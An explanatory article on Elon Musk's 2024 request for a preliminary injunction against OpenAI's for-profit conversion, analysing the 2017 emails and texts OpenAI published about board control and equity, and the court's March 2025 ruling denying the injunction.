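# OpenAI's opposition to Musk's 2024 injunction request and the emails it published

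## What Musk asked the court to stop

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Elon Musk was one of its founders and largest early donors. He left its board in February 2018, started a rival AI company, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI in 2024. On 29 November 2024 he asked a federal court in Oakland, California, for a preliminary injunction, a court order that forbids conduct while a lawsuit is pending. He mainly wanted to keep OpenAI from becoming a for-profit business in the meantime. OpenAI filed its opposition on 13 December 2024 and the same day published emails and texts, mostly from 2017, to show that Musk had once wanted a for-profit OpenAI himself. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction on 4 March 2025 but offered an early trial, which took place in 2026.

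### OpenAI's structure up to December 2024

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI, Inc. in December 2015, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers recounted in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). They thought someone other than Google should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The founding certificate ruled out "the private gain of any person". Its commitment to openness was weaker, since the corporation would only seek to open-source its technology "when applicable".

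By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could ever pay for AGI, and they argued over what to do about it. In March 2019, a year after Musk's departure, OpenAI announced a capped-profit structure, in which the nonprofit would govern a for-profit arm with limited investor returns. An OpenAI witness later testified that the cap stood "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the residual returns only after that. OpenAI also moved all its employees and substantially all its existing intellectual property into the new company. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and more in 2021, 2023 and 2024, for a total of $13.75 billion. By the time Musk went to court, most of what he wanted to keep inside the charity had left it years before. The nonprofit still had control of the business and a claim on profits above the cap.

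The for-profit conversion at issue in late 2024 would have taken that control away from the nonprofit. OpenAI (2024) published the plan on 27 December, two weeks after filing its opposition, in a post titled *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. The existing for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. It would issue ordinary shares and run the whole business. The nonprofit would receive some of those shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, which would probably make it very rich. It would spend its money on charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI's reason for the change was that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity.

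### From the first suit to the motion

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. Silicon Republic's *Musk names Microsoft as a defendant in amended OpenAI lawsuit* describes the suit as an attempt to hold OpenAI to a "founding agreement" to develop AI for humanity's benefit, and quotes the charge that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. Musk dropped the case on 11 June. OpenAI (2025) pointed out in a court filing that this was the day before a hearing on the defendants' demurrer, an objection that a claim fails in law even if every alleged fact is true.

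Musk sued again on 5 August 2024, this time in federal court. His new claims included fraud, conspiracy, false advertising and breach of an implied contract, according to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*. He alleged that OpenAI's leaders had manipulated him into giving money by promising a nonprofit they did not intend to keep.

On 14 November, Musk's lawyers, Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen, considerably expanded the case with the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), which ran to 107 pages and contained 26 claims, several under antitrust law. They attached early OpenAI emails as exhibits and gave three reasons for the new complaint: the conversion was now under way, with investment banks at work and a two-year deadline; OpenAI was extracting promises from investors not to fund its rivals; and its safety researchers were leaving in large numbers.

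Two plaintiffs joined Musk. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member and an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, sued on behalf of the nonprofit for harm done to it. xAI sued as a competitor, which brought antitrust into the case. xAI was a public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI was about to choose. The defendants included Altman, Brockman, OpenAI, Inc. and some twenty affiliated entities. The amended complaint added Microsoft and two people with ties to it: Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive who had held a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was a defendant only because he had not agreed to join as a plaintiff.

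### The four orders

Fifteen days later came the motion. Toberoff and Parkkinen, in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024), asked the judge to forbid the defendants, until the case ended, from:

- making or enforcing agreements with investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors, such as xAI;
- sharing directors between OpenAI and Microsoft, or benefiting from sensitive information that had passed through shared directors;
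- furthering the conversion of OpenAI, Inc. to a for-profit, or transferring any material assets that it, its subsidiaries or its affiliates owned or controlled;
- causing OpenAI, Inc. to do business with any entity in which a defendant had a material financial interest.

Musk's lawyers relied on only a few of their 26 claims, those where they thought the public record alone proved illegality. They had little choice, because discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, had not yet happened. Their main factual source was the amended complaint, which was "verified", meaning sworn. But many of its key passages begin "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things a plaintiff believes but doesn't know first-hand.

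The request about investors concerned OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, which valued the company at $157 billion. According to press reports, OpenAI had told investors in the round not to back its competitors. Musk's lawyers called this a group boycott, an agreement among competitors to cut a rival off from something it needs, in this case capital. They relied on the press reports and Musk's sworn statement that at least one major investor in the round had since declined to invest in xAI.

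The facts about shared directors were clearer, but both directors had already left OpenAI's board, Hoffman in March 2023 and Templeton in July 2024. Musk's lawyers replied that a resignation does not end a court's power to act, and that both still used what they had learned at OpenAI in their AI work at Microsoft.

The self-dealing request rested on nine alleged conflicts of interest on Altman's part. They included a $51 million order for chips from Rain AI, in which he had invested, and a licensing deal with Reddit, in which he held shares. In their argument, Musk's lawyers said the order should also stop OpenAI's for-profit entities from accepting further funding, which was more than the wording of the request suggests. That would have cut the company off from new outside capital for as long as the case lasted.

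The remaining request, to stop the conversion, is the only one of the four to which the 2017 emails are central. Musk's lawyers wrote as though the charity were about to become a company. Under the plan OpenAI published four weeks later, OpenAI, Inc. would have remained a nonprofit, so the first half of the request didn't match the plan well. The second half, a ban on transferring material assets, was much broader and would probably have covered the plan.

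### Strings on a gift

Musk argued against the conversion on the ground that his donations came with conditions. Most gifts to charities carry no enforceable conditions. A donor who gives a hospital money for its general purposes, for example, has no trust to enforce. But a gift for something specific, such as medical research, may create a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use donated property only for the charitable purpose it was given for. A California court looks for a sign that the donor intended to create a trust, along with some property and a charitable purpose.

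Musk also needed standing, the right of a particular person to bring a particular claim. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, the state's Supreme Court ruled in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that people with a special interest in a trust, such as its trustees, could sue too. The court still excluded the general public, to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. Justice Roger Traynor remarked in passing that donors who direct their gifts to a particular purpose also have an interest. Musk had been off OpenAI's board for more than six years, so he had to claim standing as a donor.

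His lawyers' best precedent was a 2005 case, *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*. A donor had given $1 million for a chair in cardiothoracic surgery, on condition that its holder do basic research, and sued, alleging that UCLA had failed to appoint anyone suitable. The appeals court let the suit go ahead. Toberoff and Parkkinen argued that Musk's gifts were "in no material way different". But the cases seem to differ materially, because the UCLA donor had spelled out the conditions and named where the money should go if the university broke them. Musk's lawyers had to assemble his conditions from emails and OpenAI's founding papers: that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, own the technology it developed, and work openly on safe AI.

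Musk's lawyers relied most on an exchange in September 2017. During an argument about restructuring, Musk told Altman and Brockman that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to the nonprofit, and both reassured him. His lawyers said he gave at least another $10,275,000 because of those assurances, and they dated the trust to 20 September 2017 at the latest. The date matters because conditions going back to Altman's promises in 2015 would cover everything Musk gave, while conditions beginning with the 2017 ultimatum would cover only about the last quarter. That quarter seems to have been largely rent, since the judge later found that Musk paid just under $10 million for OpenAI's office space after leaving the board.

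### How much Musk gave

The figure given for Musk's funding of OpenAI has shrunk over the years. OpenAI announced at its launch in 2015 that Musk had committed as much as $1 billion, and Musk wrote in 2023 that he had donated $100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk's *Verified First Amended Complaint* puts the figure at more than $44 million in cash. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted that figure as "undisputed" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

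Ten months later, the judge's summary-judgment order put Musk's contributions at about $38 million, and Musk gave roughly the same figure on the witness stand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. It is unclear why the figure fell by some $6 million. Leaving out rent wouldn't explain the drop, because the $38 million includes $12.7 million for offices. The lower figure is probably more reliable, since it dates from after the two sides had exchanged records.

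OpenAI says it raised $137 million in cash donations and that less than a third came from Musk. A third would be about $46 million, so either total for his donations is consistent with that. OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile with his lawyers' statement that he contributed the majority of the nonprofit's funding in its first several years, unless much of the other money came later.

Musk's cash reached OpenAI indirectly, first through YC.org, a charity that took in donations while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption, and later through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund takes a tax deduction immediately, gives up ownership of the money, and can then only recommend where it goes. OpenAI later argued that Musk had therefore made no cash donations to it and had no standing to sue over the money.

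### The test for a preliminary injunction

An injunction at this stage restrains people before anyone has proved a case against them, and courts treat it as an extraordinary measure. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to succeed on its claim and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning damage that a later court award could not put right. It must also show that the balance of equities or hardships, which compares what each side stands to lose, is in its favour, and that the order is in the public interest.

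The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California, also uses a more flexible "sliding scale" test. Under it, a plaintiff who cannot show a probable win may still get an injunction by raising "serious questions going to the merits", provided that the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor. The plaintiff must still prove irreparable harm and show that an injunction would serve the public interest. For example, a claim with an even chance of success fails the ordinary test, but it could pass on the sliding scale if an injunction would do the defendant little harm and going without one would do the plaintiff a great deal. Musk's lawyers said that his request met both tests.

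The plaintiffs' argument on irreparable harm was mostly that a conversion would be hard to undo. They wrote that OpenAI's investors were still few and sophisticated, but that many smaller investors or a public offering would make reversal virtually impossible. They cited the collapse of Sunwest Management, a $1.2 billion business with 1,200 investors, which took a federal court in Oregon nearly ten years and $155 million in expenses to unwind. The worry is fair, but it concerns harm to OpenAI's investors, and the legal test is harm to the plaintiffs. They also made a claim that concerned Musk more directly, that OpenAI was spending so fast that it might have nothing left to pay him damages.

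The only hardship Toberoff and Parkkinen conceded was that the defendants might face "some delay in their corporate restructuring". That may have been about right for an order that blocked only the conversion, at least if the trial came soon. But the concession left out the freeze on new funding that they had asked for as part of their self-dealing request.

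## The 2017 emails and texts that OpenAI published

OpenAI published a timeline from 2015 to 2023, with the emails and texts behind it, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), the post that accompanied its court filing of 13 December 2024. The filing also contained emails, according to Axios' *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk's lawsuit in court filing* (2024). OpenAI said Musk had set up a for-profit in 2017 and walked away when he couldn't control it.

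Parts of this story were already public. In March 2024, five days after Musk's first lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) published a shorter post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. Its founders wrote that Musk had wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the job of CEO, and that he withheld funding during the talks while Reid Hoffman covered salaries. They cited no document for the ownership terms, but they quoted emails on other points. Fortune (2024) reported that these emails showed Musk endorsing OpenAI's fundraising. In November, Musk's lawyers attached more emails to the amended complaint, including the exchange in which the talks collapsed. The main new material in December was documents on ownership: texts about Musk's shares, his email about the board, and the registration of a company.

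### How the talk of a for-profit began

The earliest message dates from 20 November 2015, three weeks before OpenAI's launch. Altman had proposed a nonprofit linked to Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. Musk replied that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp" (an ordinary business corporation) "with a parallel nonprofit", because paying researchers a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator stock would muddy their incentives. OpenAI replaced that reason with an ellipsis in its summary, but included the full email below the summary.

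Musk was open to a company alongside the charity from the start, but he suggested it only in passing. On 8 December 2015 he sent Altman a draft announcement that called OpenAI a nonprofit with no obligation to generate financial returns. OpenAI did not publish that draft. It appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of the court exhibits and OpenAI's posts.

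Money became the problem in 2017. In February 2016, Sutskever had told Musk that massive computer clusters helped but mattered less than ideas from top people. By June 2017 he was crediting 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs, the chips that train AI systems, within two months. Musk told him to find the cheapest way to keep computing power from being a constraint. In July Sutskever asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost at most $18 million over the next year, and estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. Musk alone gave nearly $20 million in 2017, according to his *First Amended Complaint*, so donations could have paid for the next year, but billions would have been much harder to raise that way.

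OpenAI says that it and Musk agreed that summer on a for-profit as the next step, and it published three exchanges in support:

- On 13 July, Brockman met Musk to discuss a possible merger with Cerebras, a chip start-up. That evening he texted Shivon Zilis, who was acting as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. Musk had told him that a nonprofit was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed.
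- On 21 July, Musk forwarded a news story about China's AI plans and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman answered with a plan: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit for research and hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project. Musk replied that he had "a tentative game plan" of his own to discuss.
- On 11 August, OpenAI's system beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

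None of Musk's own messages here contains the word "for-profit". When he wrote "change course" under an article about China, he might equally have meant publishing less, and he didn't specify the "next step". Brockman's text is second-hand but better evidence, because he had little reason to misreport the meeting to Musk's own go-between the same evening. But Brockman also wrote in that text that Musk was going to Sun Valley to ask someone for a donation, so Musk had not given up on charitable funding.

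OpenAI could have made its point more strongly with an update that Sutskever sent Musk on 20 July, which listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the coming tasks. Musk's lawyers had already attached the update to the complaint to show how far back the defendants' plan went, but it also suggests that Musk knew about the for-profit plans by then.

### Half the shares and four seats

By September the talks were about who would own and run the new company. On 4 September, Brockman and Zilis texted each other about Musk's terms, and one of them wrote that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60". OpenAI attributes the line to Zilis, but *OpenAI Email Archives* attributes it to Brockman. The difference matters because Zilis later sued alongside Musk, so the line would be an awkward admission for his side if she wrote it, but a future defendant's impression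 if Brockman did. Either way it is a second-hand report of a bargaining position, and OpenAI published nothing in which Musk names a percentage.

OpenAI gives even less evidence for its claim that Musk told the founders on a call that he didn't care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. It published no message or note of the call to support it.

Musk's email about the board is much stronger evidence, because he wrote it himself. He sent it to Sutskever at 12:40 a.m. on 13 September (OpenAI's summary gives the date as the 12th). He wrote that Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats, elected by the ordinary shareholders. The investors in the first round, of whom Musk would be by far the largest, would appoint "four (not three)". The fourth seat would let Musk win disagreements that would otherwise end in a three-three tie.

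Musk did not expect to keep that majority. He wanted a board of 12, or more likely 16, with seats for new investors, allies and independent members. He wrote that with 16 members he would have 25% influence, his minimum "comfort level", and that he and the other three founders would together have seven votes. Existing directors could add or remove a member only if all but one of them agreed.

| Board size | Musk's seats | Sutskever, Brockman and Altman | Others | Musk's share | Votes needed to add a director |
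|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 57% | 6 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 25% | 15 |

A single new director would have ended Musk's majority, leaving him four seats of eight. But any two directors could block an appointment, so Musk, with four seats, could apparently have prevented the dilution he was forecasting if his appointees voted as he wished. Nobody spells this out in the published messages. The other three founders could have blocked his candidates too, so a serious quarrel would probably have left the board stuck at seven, with Musk ahead by four to three. Musk may not have planned on this. He wrote that good boards almost never have a battle in which one vote is pivotal, and that he had "a really good feeling" about the talks.

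OpenAI's summary of this email is unfair to Musk. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". OpenAI quoted the first part and left out the rest, although readers could find the whole email further on. OpenAI's wording had also become stronger since March, when the founders wrote that Musk wanted "initial board control". In a December heading, OpenAI wrote that he had demanded "absolute control". That phrase comes from other people's descriptions of what he wanted, and he doesn't use it in any of the published messages.

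On 15 September, two days after the board email, a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. was created. OpenAI says Musk directed his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, to create it, and published the registration record and a franchise tax report, which confirm the name and date. Only OpenAI's account supports the claims that Musk gave the instruction and that the company was to be the future OpenAI, but the name and timing make it hard to think of another purpose. The company had the same legal form that OpenAI would choose for its own conversion in 2024. The records don't show whether any charity would have kept a role. Musk's board email doesn't mention one, and Brockman's July plan was for the nonprofit phase to end with the year.

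### The letter that ended the talks

On the afternoon of 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, they wrote, but he had also insisted on being CEO so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated being CEO. They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and said they thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. The email is good evidence that Musk asked to be CEO, because Sutskever and Brockman told him so directly, seven years before the lawsuit, and he did not dispute it in his replies.

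The letter reads more like a plea to renegotiate than a rejection of Musk's terms, which is how OpenAI presents it. Sutskever and Brockman still wanted to work with Musk, offered to give up equity and personal control, and asked all four founders to meet that day. They also pressed Altman on why the CEO title mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the idea of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their own decisions. That admission helps Musk, whose case is that his co-founders were after money. OpenAI printed it in the full letter but left it out of the summary.

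Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit," he wrote, and he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Within the hour he added that this was no ultimatum to accept the earlier proposal, which was off the table. Altman answered the next morning: "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" (In OpenAI's post all three replies carry the time 2:17 pm, probably a copying error.)

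Each side has quoted the part of this exchange that suits it. OpenAI's summary goes from the founders' fears about control straight to Musk's "Discussions are over" and the withdrawal of his proposal. It omits his demand that OpenAI continue as a nonprofit and Altman's reassuring reply, which is among the most useful sentences for Musk's case. Both appear in the emails reproduced below the summary. Musk's *First Amended Complaint* quotes the demand and the reply but reduces everything before them to "some back and forth". It leaves out that Musk was answering a letter about his own power and that he was withdrawing an offer.

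Musk's reply followed the letter and came a week after his cheerful email about board seats. In that context, it looks at least as much like anger at losing a deal he thought was nearly done as an objection to changing OpenAI's structure. Fortune (2025) wrote that the emails Musk brought to court seemingly demonstrated his displeasure at the prospect of OpenAI abandoning its original structure, which is the natural reading of the reply alone.

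It is also not quite clear what Musk was demanding. He wanted a "commitment to stay" and complained of giving free funding "for you to create a startup", which suggests he feared that Brockman and Sutskever would take his money and leave. Two days later, Zilis told him that both wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they "won't go off doing something else". She added that evening that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit". OpenAI left these emails of 22 September out of its post, and this omission probably hurts Musk's side most. The emails show his co-founders responding to his condition, whereas Altman's one cheerful line could be read as politeness. But a promise not to leave differs from a promise never to have a for-profit arm, and it isn't clear from the emails which one Musk got.

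### Tesla and the later messages

In its next heading, OpenAI states that Musk said in January 2018 that OpenAI would certainly fail "unless we merged into Tesla". The email below it doesn't quite support that. Musk wrote on 31 January that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", but he thought a major expansion of OpenAI, of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps of both might remedy this. He wrote that expanding OpenAI would need far more donations and a stronger board. In the same email, he refused to support an ICO, a sale of OpenAI's own cryptocurrency, which Altman and Brockman had been considering.

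Better evidence for the Tesla claim is an email from the next day, which OpenAI had quoted in March but did not reproduce in December. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher then working at Tesla, had suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla build self-driving cars, and the revenue would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right" and that Tesla was the only path with any hope of rivalling Google. OpenAI (2025) later said in *The court rejects Elon's latest attempt to slow OpenAI down* that Musk's own emails showed he wanted to merge a for-profit OpenAI into Tesla. "Merge" and "for-profit" are OpenAI's words, but OpenAI would hardly have remained an independent charity if it had been attached to a listed carmaker.

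Musk's lawyers wrote that he "briefly toyed" with the Tesla idea as a way to keep OpenAI in good hands and maintain its mission. They placed this before the September ultimatum in their account and dated it only "2017-2018", but the email came more than four months after the ultimatum. By then Musk had demanded a nonprofit, received assurances, and begun to favour a for-profit parent under his own leadership. Brockman still wrote on 31 January that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", another line in OpenAI's post that helps Musk.

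The remaining messages are weaker evidence of what Musk wanted. OpenAI says he told staff at a farewell meeting in February 2018 to pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year, but it published no record of the meeting. In December 2018 Altman sent Musk an update that covered video games, robot hands, language models, a computing deal with Microsoft and an offer to talk about fundraising. Musk replied "Sounds good" and suggested an evening to meet. OpenAI presents this as his response to the Microsoft deal and the fundraising offer, though he may only have been agreeing to meet. Nine days later he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He didn't say where the billions should come from, but few people would have expected donors to supply them.

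Both sides rely on one sentence Musk wrote in March 2019. When Altman sent him the draft announcement of the capped-profit company, Musk asked OpenAI to make explicit that he had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm". OpenAI calls this his only feedback, which implies that he had no objection, while his lawyers see "evident displeasure" in it. The sentence fits either reading. The structure can't have been a complete surprise to Musk, though, because Zilis had told him a year earlier that Altman was working on an investment with returns capped at 50 times the stake. OpenAI left that email out, but Musk's lawyers had put it on the court record.

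OpenAI also published texts between Altman and Zilis from October 2022. Musk had evidently complained, because Altman drafted a reply beginning "I agree this feels bad". He reminded Musk that OpenAI had offered him equity when it set up the capped-profit company, and renewed the offer. Zilis confirmed to Altman that Musk had declined the original offer. Her account is fairly good second-hand evidence, since she later joined Musk's lawsuit. But it also helps Musk, because turning down a share in the for-profit is hard to reconcile with a simple wish for money.

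### The August email that OpenAI left out

On 28 August 2017, a few minutes after midnight, Zilis sent Musk a summary of a weekend conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. The message is in the court record but not in OpenAI's post. The two had seven open questions, starting with whether Musk required absolute control. They insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They would accept Musk having near-full control at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company and power was spread more widely after two or three years. Brockman still leaned towards equal shares, but Zilis thought the two would settle for stakes slightly more than a tenth the size of Musk's. That fits the later report that Musk demanded 50 to 60%, which would have left each of them with about 6%.

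Musk answered seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should "encourage them to go start a company". Taken alone, his reply suggests he wanted no part in a for-profit, which may be why his lawyers included it. But he rejoined the negotiations within about a week. By leaving the email out, OpenAI avoided an awkward quotation from Musk but also gave up a detailed record of his co-founders bargaining with him over control. In her list of the emails Musk submitted, the judge at the US District Court for the Northern District of California described this one as setting out a corporate structure proposed by Altman and Brockman. That description is slightly inaccurate, since Altman took no part in the conversation and Zilis mostly passed on questions about Musk's own terms.

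A lawyer for Musk did not immediately respond to a request for comment the day OpenAI published its post, ARY News reported. In the complaint a month earlier, Musk's lawyers had written that Altman and Brockman "pressed Musk to agree" to turn the nonprofit into a moneymaking business. As evidence, they cited Zilis's August email, in which Brockman and Sutskever mostly want to know how much control Musk will insist on. The lawyers did not mention the equity, the four board seats or the company registered in September.

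## OpenAI's court filing and the judge's ruling

OpenAI's lawyers told the court on 13 December 2024 that Musk's motion was "just another evidence-free effort to harass a competitor" (Berg, 2024, *OpenAI Slams Musk's 'Evidence-Free' Bid To Block For-Profit*). OpenAI also said that the injunction would "debilitate OpenAI's business" and that Musk's claims were "far-fetched" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn’t stopped*). On antitrust, OpenAI and Microsoft denied any unlawful agreement between them and said that AI companies could still raise money easily (Law360, 2024, *Altman, Microsoft Downplay Market Power In Musk Injunction Move*).

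Encode, a youth-led advocacy group on AI, filed a brief supporting the injunction. Delaware's attorney general, who oversees charities incorporated in the state, also filed a brief. She took no position on the injunction but told the court that she was reviewing the conversion herself. Musk's lawyers replied that OpenAI had "not received, and may never obtain, proper approvals" from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and that the judge should intervene until it had them. OpenAI (2026) quoted that passage back to them in a later filing.

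### The hearing

Judge Gonzalez Rogers heard the motion in Oakland on 4 February 2025, three weeks late because a wildfire had destroyed Toberoff's house. She began by asking when Musk's side could be ready for trial. She said she never grants an injunction "unless I know what the endgame is", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). She had last granted one in 2020, in Epic Games' suit against Apple, but only in part, and the trial followed within eight months. She thought Musk's request was much too broad and told Toberoff that his wording "would effectively have me running the business".

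The judge also asked why Musk would give $45 million without a written contract. Toberoff answered that Musk and Altman had been close, and that Musk had made clear he would not invest in a for-profit company. "It's just a lot of money to do on a handshake," she said. But she thought the state-law claims were probably plausible, and told both sides that "something is going to trial in this case". Ortutay and O'Brien also quoted her as saying that what Musk said might be true and that he would have to testify.

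The judge said it was "a stretch to claim irreparable harm in this case" because she had "billionaires versus billionaires" in front of her. Ortutay and O'Brien took the remark to be about the conversion, but Law360 reported that she was answering Toberoff's argument that OpenAI was cutting its rivals off from investors, and that she pointed out Musk had already raised $11 billion. Law360's account fits her later ruling better, since she rejected irreparable harm on the investor claim but was much more receptive to it on the conversion.

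### Antitrust and self-dealing

The judge denied all four requests on 4 March, in a 16-page order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The request about investors failed mainly for lack of evidence. xAI relied on articles in the Financial Times, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal, which the judge gave little weight because they were hearsay, second-hand statements that nobody could cross-examine. xAI admitted it couldn't produce a declaration from a single investor. It filed some declarations with its reply, but the judge disregarded them as late and said they would not have changed the result. One also contained hearsay, since xAI's finance chief was repeating an OpenAI investor's statement to him that it wouldn't back xAI because of OpenAI's rule.

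OpenAI's brief gave an innocent reason for wanting loyal investors, saying that a venture capital firm that knows a start-up's secrets could misuse them if it is also closely involved with a competitor. The judge said xAI had not rebutted this. At the hearing she had also ordered a sworn declaration from Altman. In it, he called Musk's allegation false and said he had told no investor in the October 2024 round that the right to invest depended on avoiding OpenAI's rivals, and that to his knowledge nobody else at OpenAI had done so. OpenAI had told certain investors with continuing access to confidential information that it would end that access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors.

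Altman had an obvious interest in the outcome, and nobody had cross-examined him. He also conceded in his declaration that some investors could lose their access if they backed a rival. But the declaration was sworn and largely first-hand, and Musk's side had nothing comparable from anyone in the funding round.

The judge also found no evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a boycott, and no irreparable harm to xAI. xAI had not denied raising more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's investors. Law360 reported that before the hearing, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had argued that a boycott is still illegal even if its victim can raise money elsewhere. That argument is about legality, so it doesn't conflict with the judge's use of the $11 billion to decide whether xAI needed emergency protection.

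The request about shared directors failed because Hoffman and Templeton had both left before Musk's lawyers first raised the claim in November 2024. At the hearing, the judge had nonetheless said that Templeton "actually should not be there", since she saw no point in a Microsoft executive attending OpenAI's board meetings except to report back. Musk's lawyers relied on *United States v. W.T. Grant Co.*, a 1953 Supreme Court decision under which a director's resignation during a lawsuit does not automatically end the case. The judge held that this rule helps only plaintiffs who had a live complaint when they filed it. Musk's lawyers therefore needed evidence that the overlap was about to resume, but had little more than Hoffman's remarks that he was unhappy to have left.

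The judge did not rule on Altman's alleged conflicts of interest. Under California law, only the attorney general, the corporation or its members, its directors and officers, and anyone the attorney general authorizes can sue over self-dealing at a charity. Musk and Zilis were former members, and the attorney general had not answered their request for authorization. The judge dismissed the self-dealing claim, the claim about directors, and Musk's personal part in the boycott claim, but xAI's boycott claim stayed in the case.

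### Whether Musk's gifts created a trust

OpenAI did worse on the charitable trust claim. Its lawyers argued that there was no evidence that "Altman, Brockman, or OpenAI solicited his donations subject to these commitments". The judge disagreed, pointing to early emails about OpenAI's altruistic aims and to the reassurances Altman and Brockman gave when they saw that Musk was upset. She called the emails "highly suggestive".

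But she did not think they were enough for an injunction. Nobody had drawn up a contract or a gift document with terms, and she found it "debatable" whether emails and social media posts could take the place of one. She listed seven emails or exchanges from 2015 to 2017, most of which are thin evidence that Musk attached conditions to his gifts:

- In June 2015, Musk answered "Agree on all" to a plan of Altman's that included a nonprofit.
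- In December 2015 and February 2016, he wrote about competing with better-staffed rivals and hiring the best people. Neither passage in her list mentions the nonprofit.
- In March 2016, he answered "Sounds good" to Brockman's description of OpenAI's altruistic aims.
- In April 2016, he wrote that no one company or person should control AI, which is a view about power more than about corporate form.
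- In August 2017, he told Zilis that his co-founders should go and start a company.
- In September 2017, he said he would stop funding OpenAI without a firm commitment, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

Only the last exchange contains an explicit condition on Musk's money. The judge also listed some of Musk's posts on X, but these date from 2023 and 2024, too late to show what anyone had agreed in 2017.

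In *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025), Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor at Delaware Law School, asked whether Altman's reply created a valid claim or was an "illusory promise", which commits the speaker to nothing. She also said that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting, just as a parent cannot choose a grown child's career. That seems too strong for California, where a court can find a charitable trust without a formal contract if the donor's intention is clear enough.

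The judge contrasted the emails with evidence that Musk had "considered the possibility of being the one to turn OpenAI into a for-profit". She called this the defendants' counter-evidence, but the document she cited was Exhibit 16 to Musk's own complaint. She didn't describe the exhibit, but it is almost certainly the correspondence about Tesla from early 2018. The *First Amended Complaint* cites it for Musk's interest in using Tesla as OpenAI's "cash cow" and his refusal to support a cryptocurrency sale. The complaint also quotes his warning that the sale would cause "a massive loss of credibility", words that appear in the email of 31 January 2018 that OpenAI published in December. Musk endorsed the "cash cow" idea on 1 February.

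It is less clear how many of the messages OpenAI published the judge had seen. Reuters' *OpenAI fires back at Elon Musk bid to block for-profit conversion* (2024) and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Musk Backed For-Profit Plan Before Trying to Stop It* (2024) described them as published on OpenAI's website, while Axios reported that the court filing also contained emails. Either way, the judge cited none of the documents on ownership and control that were new in December.

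Those documents would arguably have helped OpenAI more than Exhibit 16 did. Musk wrote about Tesla four months after the September assurances, and a donor's later change of mind wouldn't obviously cancel an existing trust. He sent his board email a week before the assurances, so it is better evidence of what he would have accepted at the time. OpenAI's best evidence seems to have mattered more in the press than in this ruling.

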